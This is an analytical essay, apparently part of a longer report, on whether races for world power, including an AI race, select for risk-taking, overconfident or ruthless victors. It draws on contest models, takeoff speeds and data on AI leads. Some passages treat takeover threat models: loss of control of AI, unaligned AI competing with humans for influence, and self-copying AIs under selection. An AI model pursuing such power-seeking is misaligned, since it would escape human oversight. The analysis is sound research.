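Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that patent races and similar contests only sometimes eliminate cautious players, although economists had long supposed that they generally do. In their model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m players. Each player inherits a habit of choosing a particular lottery. The player who draws the highest number in a group has m offspring with the same habit, and the rest have none.

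Consider three lotteries, each with an average of 1:

- a steady one that always pays 1;
- a modest gamble that pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0;
- a long shot that pays 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25.

When players meet in pairs, it matters how often a player comes out ahead, not by how much. The modest gamble beats the steady lottery two times in three, the steady lottery beats the long shot just as often, and the long shot beats the modest gamble five times in nine. Each lottery loses more often than it wins against one of the others, so a preference for risk as such has no general advantage.

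Larger groups favour long-shot players. One steady player among four long-shot players wins only if all four miss, a 19.8 per cent chance, just under an equal share of 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, in a population with only these two types, long-shot players die out in groups of two or three, both types persist in groups of four, and steady players die out in groups of five or more. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that if groups are large enough, the lottery with the best chance of extremely good results takes over, even if it does worse the rest of the time.

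They also study a population in which all members compete in one contest and the single winner founds the next generation, apart from occasional mutants. This looks more like a race for world power, and the result is weaker. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chances and another scores 0 or 2. The first type is never worse off, and it takes over when many small groups compete. In one very large contest, however, somebody almost always scores 2, so the difference between 1 and 0 hardly ever affects who wins. The population spends about half its time as each type. Risk-taking reliably prevails in the single contest only if it gives some chance of a result that cautious players cannot reach.

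### When contestants choose their risks

Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, model contestants who choose how much to gamble. Each contestant is either able or less able, and knows its own type but not its rivals'. If they play safe, the able get the second-best of four possible results and the less able get the third-best. Gambling brings either the best or the worst. In one example, half of all potential contestants are able, and a gamble succeeds 25 per cent of the time for the able and 20 per cent for the less able.

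With two contestants, everybody plays safe in equilibrium. A less able contestant then always loses to an able one, but gambling would reduce its even chance against another less able one. An able contestant wins 75 per cent of these contests. With three contestants, the less able start to gamble, and the share won by an able contestant falls to 66.5 per cent, based on the win probabilities in the working paper's proof. The proof itself gives 48.5 per cent because it miscounts the mixed groups. With an unlimited number of contestants, everybody gambles, and an able contestant wins 56 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if the winner were picked at random.

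A stronger pool of contestants can have the same effect. In the two-person contest, less able contestants begin to gamble once able ones make up more than 60 per cent of the pool. At that point, the chance that an able contestant wins drops from 84 to 74 per cent. Hvide and Kristiansen also let contestants make their results as variable as they liked without penalty. The less able then chose ever more variance until the contest became a pure lottery.

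In *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), large rewards and long odds also encourage risk-taking, especially by weaker competitors, and make the selection noisier. Noise weakens selection for ruthlessness as well as ability. If chance largely decides the winner, the winner's values will probably resemble those of the contenders in general.

### When the cautious do better

Contenders can also compete by spending money or effort, and whoever spends more has a greater chance of winning. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) show that the more cautious contender always has the better chance under limited liability, which caps a loser's losses. Without limited liability, the more cautious contender may or may not have the better chance, because caution has two opposing effects. A cautious contender may spend less because it dislikes staking resources on an uncertain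 prize, but it may also spend more to reduce its chance of losing.

A simple example constructed for this report shows how limited liability favours a risk-averse contestant. Two players compete for a prize worth 1, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. The winner pays for its spending out of the prize, and the loser ends up with nothing however much it spent. If both players are risk-neutral, each spends a third of the prize. If one is instead risk-averse and values any sum at its square root, it spends about 0.47, its rival spends about 0.36, and it wins 56 per cent of the time. The risk-averse player spends more because a somewhat smaller prize matters less to it than the danger of getting nothing.

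*Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, a theoretical and laboratory study of two-player contests, finds that greater risk aversion lowers a player's odds of winning unless the player already has a large enough advantage. If the prize is large enough, a less able but bolder player can win at least as often as an abler, more cautious one. The experiment confirmed both patterns. Ireland (2004) adds that a more risk-averse player may sometimes be the more aggressive one, and that over a sequence of contests risk aversion narrows the difference in how many each player wins.

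Control of the world is about as large a prize as there could be, which favours contenders who like risk. But a state that expects to lose everything if defeated has no reason to save its resources, much like a player with limited liability, and fear may drive it to spend more than a bolder rival. Winning by heavy spending is therefore weak evidence that a contender likes risk.

### Why overconfidence can pay

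Overconfidence is the belief that one is stronger or more able than one really is. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) examines whether selection could favour this mistake.

In one model, two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each claims the resource when it thinks it is the stronger, but it misjudges its rival's strength by a random error. Overconfident individuals also overrate their own strength by a fixed amount.

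A rough example shows why overconfidence can help. Suppose an individual thinks it is exactly as strong as its rival, the rival claims the resource half the time, and each would win half of their fights. Let r be the value of the resource and c what each loses by fighting. If the individual claims the resource, it gets r half the time and an average of r/2 − c the other half, which makes 3r/4 − c/2 overall. Claiming is therefore better than holding back, which earns nothing, whenever r is more than about two-thirds of c. An unbiased individual ignores this because it compares only strengths, whereas one that slightly overrates itself makes the claim and gains. When r is lower, an individual that underrates itself does better.

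In Johnson and Fowler's simulations, overconfidence evolves when the value of the contested resource divided by the cost of fighting (r/c) exceeds about 0.7, assuming errors follow a normal distribution. This threshold falls to 0.45 if fighting costs the winner only a fifth of what it costs the loser. In a simpler version, where every error is the same size, overconfidence takes over completely when r/c is above 1.5, and underconfidence can do so when it is below 1/3. Between these values the population is either a mixture of the two types or, if errors are small, unbiased. The most successful degree of bias also grows with uncertainty, so Johnson and Fowler expect especially strong overconfidence about new technologies, foreign powers and untested leaders.

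If rivals could destroy each other, the cost of a clash, c, may be many times the value of the prize, r, even when the prize is world power. The race would then fall below the threshold for overconfidence, and the model would favour underconfident contenders.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated wars among states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each run started with fifty states, and in most runs one state ended up controlling the whole map. A state attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if it estimates that chance at above one half. When it decides whether to attack, it multiplies its own resources by a fixed confidence factor, where 1 means no bias, but the outcome depends on its actual resources. In every setting they tried without an added cost of fighting, the median factor at the end was above 1, and it averaged about 1.6. States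 with extremely high factors did badly.

Overconfident states lose more wars but also start more. Some of them win several in a row by luck, and every conquest brings resources for the next one. They are also more likely to attack a weak state while another neighbour is attacking it, which makes the victim split its forces.

The advantage of overconfidence shrinks as war becomes more costly. It reverses if states are willing to attack when the odds are against them, because overconfident states then start too many wars against stronger opponents. The model has no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues agree could protect weak states. They also report that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945, and they doubt that overconfidence still benefits states.

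### Do these models select for false beliefs?

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, object that accounts of this kind don't separate bias in what an individual believes from bias in what it achieves. McKay and Efferson similarly object that such a theory may describe only biased behaviour. In Johnson and Fowler's model, an individual that held accurate beliefs and weighed r against c could make the same claims as an overconfident one. The model therefore shows selection for bold behaviour, and overconfidence is one simple way to produce it.

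Later work does not give the theory clear support. Jefferson argues that empirical evidence contradicts the related hypothesis that optimism evolved because it is advantageous when success brings large gains and failure brings small losses. In the model from *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016), bluffing tends to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence. A bluffer knows its own strength and misleads others about it, so this would be selection for deceit more than for error.

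Confident talk may also go with careful conduct. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Overconfidence encourages people to act, while loss aversion restrains them. As de Meza says in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, "People talk confidently but act cautiously." A leader who rose by sounding certain might be less reckless in office than their speeches suggest.

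### How promotion picks confident chief executives

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor model a competition among managers to become chief executive, in which the board judges ability by results. Most managers dislike risk and hold back. An overconfident manager underestimates a project's risk, takes on more of it, and so has a better chance of an outstanding result. The board, acting in the shareholders' interest, is more likely to promote that manager than an equally able one with accurate beliefs.

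The advantage of having more variable results depends on the number of rivals. Suppose that all the managers are equally able and have normally distributed results, but one manager's results have twice the standard deviation of everyone else's. That manager comes top 50 per cent of the time against one rival, about 40 per cent against two and about 24 per cent against nine. If all the managers' results were equally variable, the figures would be 50, 33 and 10 per cent, so the extra variability gives no advantage against a single rival.

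In Goel and Thakor's model, moderate overconfidence can raise a company's value by offsetting a chief executive's excessive caution. Beyond a certain point it lowers value, and the board dismisses chief executives who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid.

It is easier to find evidence that chief executives are overconfident than evidence that promotion selects for overconfidence. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) cites studies that found overconfidence in chief executives, finance directors, fund managers, and poker and chess players. It also cites the finding that most drivers think they are better than the median driver. If nearly everyone is overconfident, winners would be too even without selection, so a test of selection would have to compare winners with the people they beat.

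### What extreme success says about the winner

Chance can produce an exceptional winner even if nobody deliberately takes risks. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the top performers may be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* attributes this to reinforcement, in which early success makes later success more likely. Exceptional records tend to come from settings with strong reinforcement, where early luck can outweigh merit.

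In an invented example, half of a large group of people are able and succeed at a task 70 per cent of the time, while the other half are ordinary and succeed 50 per cent of the time. Everyone attempts ten tasks. For half of each type, the ten results are independent. For the rest, the first result determines the other nine, perhaps because a first success attracts money and staff.

Of the people who succeed exactly eight times out of ten, 84 per cent are able, compared with 59 per cent of those who succeed all ten times. Those with eight successes must all come from the setting where attempts are independent, and a good record there is hard to get by luck. Almost all the perfect records come from people whose first success led to the rest.

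*A normative theory of luck* compares Denrell and Liu's model with a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which winning under intense competition reflects excessive risk-taking rather than better strategy. Under March's model, an observer can infer something about the winner's recklessness. Denrell and Liu's model requires no risk-taking, only a self-reinforcing early advantage.

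A decisive strategic advantage could arise in this way, for instance if a small lead in AI let the leader build better AI sooner. The victor might then be an ordinary contender that was lucky at the right moment. This weakens premise 2, since ruthlessness would have had little effect on the outcome. But the victor might be no more careful or capable than its rivals.

### The unilateralist's curse

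In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different way that selection can favor mistaken people. In their scenario, several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous technology. They all want the best outcome, but they estimate the consequences separately. If each acts on its own estimate, the action happens as soon as one group thinks it worthwhile, and that is most likely to be the group that most underestimates the danger.

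Suppose the action would do 1 unit of net harm, and each group's estimate of its net benefit contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group that acts whenever its estimate is positive would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With five such groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. None of the groups has bad motives or worse judgement than the others. If the five groups went ahead only when a majority favoured it, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

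Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that groups in this position should lean towards conformity. They could pool their evidence, defer to their collective judgement, or treat the fact that others have held back as evidence against acting. A group could do the last of these alone. But contenders in a race have less reason to trust one another, since a warning about danger may be a rival's attempt to slow them down. They may also share the same evidence and make the same mistakes, in which case each additional contender adds less risk than calculated.

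The curse determines who starts a race more clearly than who wins it. As in the Stag Hunt, one optimistic contender can set off the race, and any contender that joins might then win. The starter's early lead may still make it the most likely winner, and a disaster in its own laboratory may be the most likely way for it to lose.

### From contests to a race for world power

The final race would probably have only a few contenders, which would weaken most of the effects that favor risk-taking and overconfidence. A long shot can be a better strategy than steady play in a group of five but a worse one against a single rival. If the two rivals are equally able, extra variance gives neither an advantage. A weaker contender still gains by gambling, because it would otherwise probably lose, while a leader does better to play safe. The leader may also be able to cancel a rival's gamble by making the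 same one, so that both succeed or fail together. With two or three contenders, a win by a weaker one is therefore better evidence of risk-taking than a win by the strongest.

This applies only to the final contest. The leaders of those few contenders may have risen through companies, parties or armies with hundreds of competitors, where taking long shots was more likely to help them win.

Repeated choices also tend to work against gamblers. Suppose that one contender gains 5 in each round and its rival gains 10 with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise nothing. The rival is ahead 40 per cent of the time after one round, 27 per cent after nine and 15 per cent after 25, because its average gain is lower and luck matters less over more rounds. This holds only if gains simply add up. If an early gain makes the next one larger, as in Johnson and colleagues' wars of conquest, a lucky first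 gamble may decide the contest. The speed of AI progress affects whether a laggard has time to catch up.

Advisers and institutions can restrain a bold leader, as Goel and Thakor's board does, but only if they hear accurate information and have the power to object. A ruler who dismisses doubters loses both their information and their objections. Johnson and colleagues argue that overconfidence would spread faster if states copied successful conquerors. But states could also learn how strong they are, because an overconfident state loses more often than it expects to. The simulated states have a fixed confidence factor and never learn this, so the simulation probably exaggerates how long overconfidence would last among contenders that keep good records and can survive a defeat.

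### Mistaken beliefs and bad aims

Johnson and colleagues distinguish three traits that can lead to the same attack. An aggressive state attacks whether or not it expects to win. A risk-taking state knows the odds are poor and attacks anyway. An overconfident state attacks because it believes it will win. Selection acts on the attack, whatever the reason for it, so a contest that rewards attacking may favour all three.

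Only some of these traits amount to ruthlessness. A contender that sincerely thinks the danger to others is negligible may have ordinary values and have misjudged the risk. Evidence that races favor overconfident contenders therefore supports premise 2 in one respect, since the winner will have behaved dangerously, but it does not support premise 3. Overconfidence could also explain conduct that might look like evidence of ruthless values.

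The two explanations can predict different behavior when the evidence changes. A contender that is merely mistaken should slow down when it learns that the danger is greater than it thought, while a ruthless one will look for a way to continue. Compton, by Polborn's account, accepted the danger of the atomic bomb only once it seemed tiny, which suggests that his estimate mattered to him. The test is harder to apply to a contender that wants to believe the reassuring estimate.

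Victory does not automatically correct a false belief. The winner has taken a series of risks that succeeded, and it may reasonably but wrongly treat this success as proof of its judgement. Its defeated rivals can no longer show it otherwise, and the advisers who urged caution will appear to have been wrong. A winner that wants accurate beliefs still has a reason to look for its errors, though a winner with bad aims has no such reason to change them. But a winner that underestimates the risk of losing control of its AI may lose power in its next gamble, before it learns that the earlier ones succeeded by luck.

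## How many rounds of selection come before an unbeatable lead

A round of selection is one contest, after which losers drop out or shrink and winners go on to the next. A trait that slightly improves a contender's chances hardly changes who wins one round, but over many rounds the contenders who have it can take over the field. So the number of rounds matters as much as the reasons ruthless contenders might win more often, such as cutting corners on safety. If one contender pulls ahead suddenly, there may be time for only one or two rounds, and the winner will probably resemble the field it came from.

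### What repeated contests do to the odds

Suppose that 10 per cent of contenders are ruthless and that they come through each round w times as often as the others. The odds that a surviving contender is ruthless start at 1:9 and multiply by w every round. If the starting share is p, the share after n rounds is

p·wⁿ / (p·wⁿ + 1 − p).

With w = 2, the odds rise to 2:9 after one round, 8:9 after three and 32:9 after five, which are shares of 18, 47 and 78 per cent. The table gives the shares for other values of w.

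| w | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11% | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| 1.3 | 13% | 20% | 29% | 61% |
| 2 | 18% | 47% | 78% | 99% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A w of 2 is hard to reach when contenders meet in pairs, because some ruthless ones meet each other and one of them must lose. If 10 per cent of the field is ruthless and a ruthless contender beats an ordinary one two times in three, ruthless contenders survive 65 per cent of rounds and ordinary ones 48 per cent, so w is only about 1.3. A w of 2 would require ruthless contenders to win about 95 per cent of their meetings with ordinary ones. The hostile team in the earlier worked example, which won 57 per cent of disaster-free races against a milder rival, has a w of about 1.14. Ten rounds at that rate would raise the ruthless share from 10 to about 30 per cent.

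The size of the field also limits the number of rounds. If each round eliminates half the contenders, a field of eight allows only three rounds, while a field of a thousand allows ten. Newcomers weaken selection further. Suppose w = 2 and newcomers fill half the places after each round. If 10 per cent of the newcomers are ruthless, the ruthless share of the field never rises above 25 per cent, however many rounds follow.

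### Takeoff speed and a sudden lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom links the number of contenders at the end to takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does most of this work itself, every gain in its ability adds to the effort, and progress may become explosive.

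If two projects are six months apart and the takeoff lasts a week, the first finishes before the second begins. Bostrom therefore thinks a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably advance together, and a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. A fast takeoff leaves at most one round of selection at the end, so the table's first column applies to the objection from the race.

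In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a slower takeoff could also produce a single winner. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as those 30 years.

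A project could build an unbeatable lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their usual pace while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He put the chance that one project could take over the world, if it chose to, at 30 per cent or more.

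He later withdrew a key step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused two kinds of lead, the number of secret ideas a project holds and the time a rival needs to catch up. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project uses only its own ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If the leader discovers only a tenth of the new ideas it uses and takes the rest from a public stock that its rival can also use, its lead in time shrinks.

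If a project holds three years' worth of secret discoveries and everyone then starts discovering things ten times faster, a rival can make up the difference in less than four months. Kokotajlo's argument requires a three-year lead at that faster pace. He concluded that keeping such a lead would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage, and that a company might take over a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

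### Whether the first to build it would dominate

Winning the race to a powerful AI may not end the competition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field. They describe progress as a series of numbered levels, where an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, which followers can shorten by training their own models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally rate AI companies' security against theft at two or three on a scale of one to five. A state that expected to lose might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

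An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could still open a long lead. It would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly.

Their doubts partly support the objection, because no victor's values can become permanent while nobody can dominate. But the doubts also weaken it, because the contest then lasts longer and its outcome depends partly on theft, sabotage and military strikes. A contender unwilling to use these methods is at a greater disadvantage than one that only tests its models more carefully. A race in which leads keep collapsing may therefore have both more rounds and a higher w.

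### Winning by outgrowing everyone else

A country might also get a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that AI and robots can do all work, so that more output buys more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones. An economy of initial size Y₀ follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where k sets the pace. If two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, the formula eventually gives the larger one infinite output, which no real economy could reach. Halfway to that point, the larger economy has 67 per cent of world output, and nine-tenths of the way there it has 86 per cent.

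Trade changes the result, because the countries left behind can form a bloc and grow as one economy. The leader must therefore start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, German factories would build the robots, and other countries would copy the designs. The leader could prevent this only through a large, coordinated effort. Forethought suggests that an American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian states, or a small group might after seizing power in a coup. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes that the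 spread of technology is such an obstacle, for the same reason as Kokotajlo. The commenter argues that people leak and spy at a human pace, so a country progressing at 100 times normal speed would not lose its ideas 100 times faster.

The route looks peaceful, and a country could take it without being more ruthless than its rivals, except in the case of a coup. A country that wins because a small group has crushed opposition at home has gone through a severe round of selection before the international contest starts.

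Outgrowing others can also create further rounds. If 100 people each control an equal share of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to their partners. Repeating this leaves 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people, after seven rounds. In each round, the survivors abandon nearly half their allies. With w = 2, seven rounds would take the ruthless share from 10 to 93 per cent. Forethought thinks a shared ideology, binding commitments or a government able to stop its own factions might prevent this. Members who foresee the sequence also have a reason to refuse the first step.

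A single company might also gain an unbeatable lead, though Forethought considers this unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Competitors would have little time to respond, so the contest would amount to one round of selection, and the company's leaders would win with whatever values they had at the start.

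*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, simulates two competing economic blocs, one of which has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The blocs return to parity in 20 to 24 per cent of runs whatever the head start, but a longer head start makes extreme gaps more common. If investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year one.

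These percentages depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. The parameter that determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself is drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead is self-reinforcing by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produce 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control. Its more useful finding here is that even with a self-reinforcing lead, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years to appear on average. A head start of a few months might therefore settle which bloc wins while leaving a decade for people inside that bloc to compete for control of it.

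### How long leads in AI last

So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

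Leads between countries last longer. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI puts the average gap in score at 8 points. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month figure is therefore only a rough guide, because either progress in 2026 has been faster than the trend or the two averages are not quite comparable.

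Seven weeks is about 0.13 years, less than half the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient. Seven months falls within his range, but he meant a lead that lasts into a period of much faster progress, and by his later argument such a lead would shrink as progress sped up. The figures are therefore weak evidence that any company is close to an unbeatable lead, and slightly stronger evidence that a country might get one.

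The figures also count models, so they include a change of leader when the leading developer replaces its own best model. The index can rank only the models that Epoch has scores for. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" and hoard their innovations, and a lead hidden in that way would not appear in the figures.

In a round of selection, losers drop out or shrink, so the 17 changes of leader should not be counted as 17 rounds. A developer that loses first place can keep its staff, chips and customers and lead again a few months later. *Superintelligence* allowed for a moderate takeoff of months or years, and Tom Davidson's forecast, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is an example. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman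 within another year. If the lead changed every seven weeks, it would change about 30 times in those four years. If one in ten of these changes ruined a competitor or forced it into a merger, there would be three rounds of selection. With w = 1.3, the ruthless share would rise from 10 to 20 per cent over those three rounds.

### Selection before the final race

The contenders in a fast last phase have already been through rounds of selection. The founders of the leading companies beat other founders, their companies outlasted other companies, and the states involved survived centuries of wars. If a leader has come through ten rounds with w = 1.3, the chance that this leader is ruthless is already 61 per cent, and one more round raises it only to 67 per cent. The speed of the takeoff would then have little effect on that chance.

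Some of the earlier contests may have penalised ruthlessness, because investors, voters and colleagues also reject people they don't trust. If w were 1.3 in five of the ten rounds and 0.8 in the other five, the share would be 12 per cent. The effects of the rounds also accumulate only if the same trait helps each time and the same contender carries it forward, and a company may succeed for different reasons than its founder did.

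Starting from Tomasik's default guess also risks counting the earlier rounds twice, because he bases it on today's elites and it already includes whatever selection produced them. Anyone who uses that guess should multiply only by the rounds still to come. An estimate that starts from the general population has to include the earlier rounds too, which means estimating w for contests that nobody has measured in this way.

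### Machines that go through generations quickly

Calendar time is a poor measure of the number of rounds if the contenders are AI systems. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less, and AIs could copy themselves just as fast. Suppose that one type doubles every 10 days and another every 11. The odds in favour of the faster type double every 110 days, so its share rises from 10 to about 53 per cent in a year. If the doubling times are 1 day and 1.1 days, its share rises from 10 to over 99 per cent in less than four months. A takeoff of a year or two could therefore be long enough for thorough selection among AIs, although human organisations would have time for only a round or two.

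Fast copying alone does not produce many rounds of selection. Exact copies do not differ, so selection can act only between lineages. It stops once one lineage has taken over, unless training or learning produces new differences. A shortage of chips would slow the process.

The strength of selection also depends on who decides what to copy. Selection has a lot of variation to act on if thousands of companies keep modifying their agents and retain whichever earn the most, but almost none if a developer runs millions of copies of one approved model. In either case, a type that spreads faster need not be more ruthless, since it may just be cheaper to run.

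### Changing before losing

Contenders may change their conduct before they lose a round. Bostrom calls this an anticipatory effect, as when the protective country in his example abandons its policy early. Competition could therefore have its full effect on conduct before anyone has dropped out, and a sudden lead would not prevent that.

Anticipation also changes the odds calculation. If every contender turns ruthless in advance, they all behave alike, so w falls to 1 and no number of further rounds changes the mix of values.

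An organisation can also adapt by replacing people. A board that expects to lose may dismiss a cautious chief executive and appoint a ruthless one, and a frightened government may promote its hardliners. Selection has then favoured a ruthless leader inside the organisation, even though no round has taken place among organisations. Fear can cause this selection even if the rival is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that one side's decision to race can convince the other that it must race too.

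### Forming a singleton earlier or later

Judged on selection alone, the earliest singleton would be the best, because its founders would have been through the fewest rounds. But an early singleton has also had less time to learn what it is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of ability. Racing also leaves less time to decide what a singleton should do with its power, and to draft and test limits on it.

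Delay also lets others judge contenders' character by their record in earlier contests, and avoid or oppose the worst of them. Small accidents may ruin reckless contenders before the stakes become too high.

Suppose the singleton turns out well only if the victor is not ruthless and avoids a disastrous mistake, and that these two conditions are independent. If the race ended now, the chance of a good outcome would be (1 − s)c, where s is the chance that the victor would be ruthless and c is the chance that it would avoid such a mistake. If one more round multiplies the odds of a ruthless victor by w, it divides 1 − s by 1 + s(w − 1). Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies c by more than 1 + s(w − 1).

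With s = 10 per cent and w = 2, the threshold is 1.1, so if the chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake is 50 per cent now, another round must raise it above 55 per cent to be worthwhile. After three such rounds s is 47 per cent, and a fourth would have to raise the chance from 50 to more than 73 per cent. Each successive round therefore needs a larger improvement to justify it. With w = 1.1 and s = 10 per cent, the threshold is only 1.01, and almost any useful learning would justify another round. The case for hurrying depends on the ruthless having a strong and lasting advantage, which the race models do not show when contenders can match one another.

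The formula applies a penalty for each round of selection, but learning depends on time, and more time doesn't have to mean more rounds. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Either of the last two could allow years of deliberation and testing with few rounds of selection, because contenders would have less to gain by being ruthless. Without them, a contender that stops to think is likely to be overtaken by one that doesn't.

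## Whether competition selects values or only behaviour

Premise 3 is that competition favours ruthless values as well as ruthless behaviour. The main reply is that a patient agent with almost any terminal values can do whatever wins now and use what it gains for its own aims later. If every serious contender does this, we can learn very little about the winner's values from its victory.

### Winning first, spending later

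Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a clear version of the reply in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like Carlsmith's, care only about expanding. Although the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can expand at close to top speed. If the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

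In the earlier example of two powers, one grows more slowly because it protects its eudaemonic citizens. If that power had the same values but postponed the protection, it would still hold half of their combined wealth after five centuries, and it would be about 130 times as rich as if it had protected them from the start. But everyone who lived during those five centuries would have gone without the protection.

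The remark by Paul Christiano that Tomasik quotes rests on the same idea. In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applies it to a contest between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

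Christiano assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with comparable resources could use a similar strategy to gain about as much influence, and could decide later how to use it. In his example, unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Suppose the humans form 99 groups and each can compete for influence as well as the AI can. All 100 parties are then in the same position, so none of them, including the AI, should expect more than 1 per cent of the influence in the end. This result comes from Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher.

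The symmetry holds only on average. If the contest ends with a single victor, a contender with 1 per cent of the resources has a 1 per cent chance of getting the whole future, rather than a guaranteed 1 per cent of it. The victor's values are therefore a random draw from the field, weighted by resources. If a tenth of equally strong contenders have ruthless values, the chance that the victor has them is one in ten, however many rounds come first.

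The reply also depends on the contest ending. An agent that postpones its real aims while it has rivals will act like a Locust forever if it always has rivals. A singleton ends the contest because its founder has no competitors left. The reply is therefore more useful to defenders of a singleton than to people who hope that good values will survive open-ended competition. Even with a singleton, the victor has to recognise that it has won, because it will lose if it stops competing too early and will never pursue its real aims if it never feels secure.

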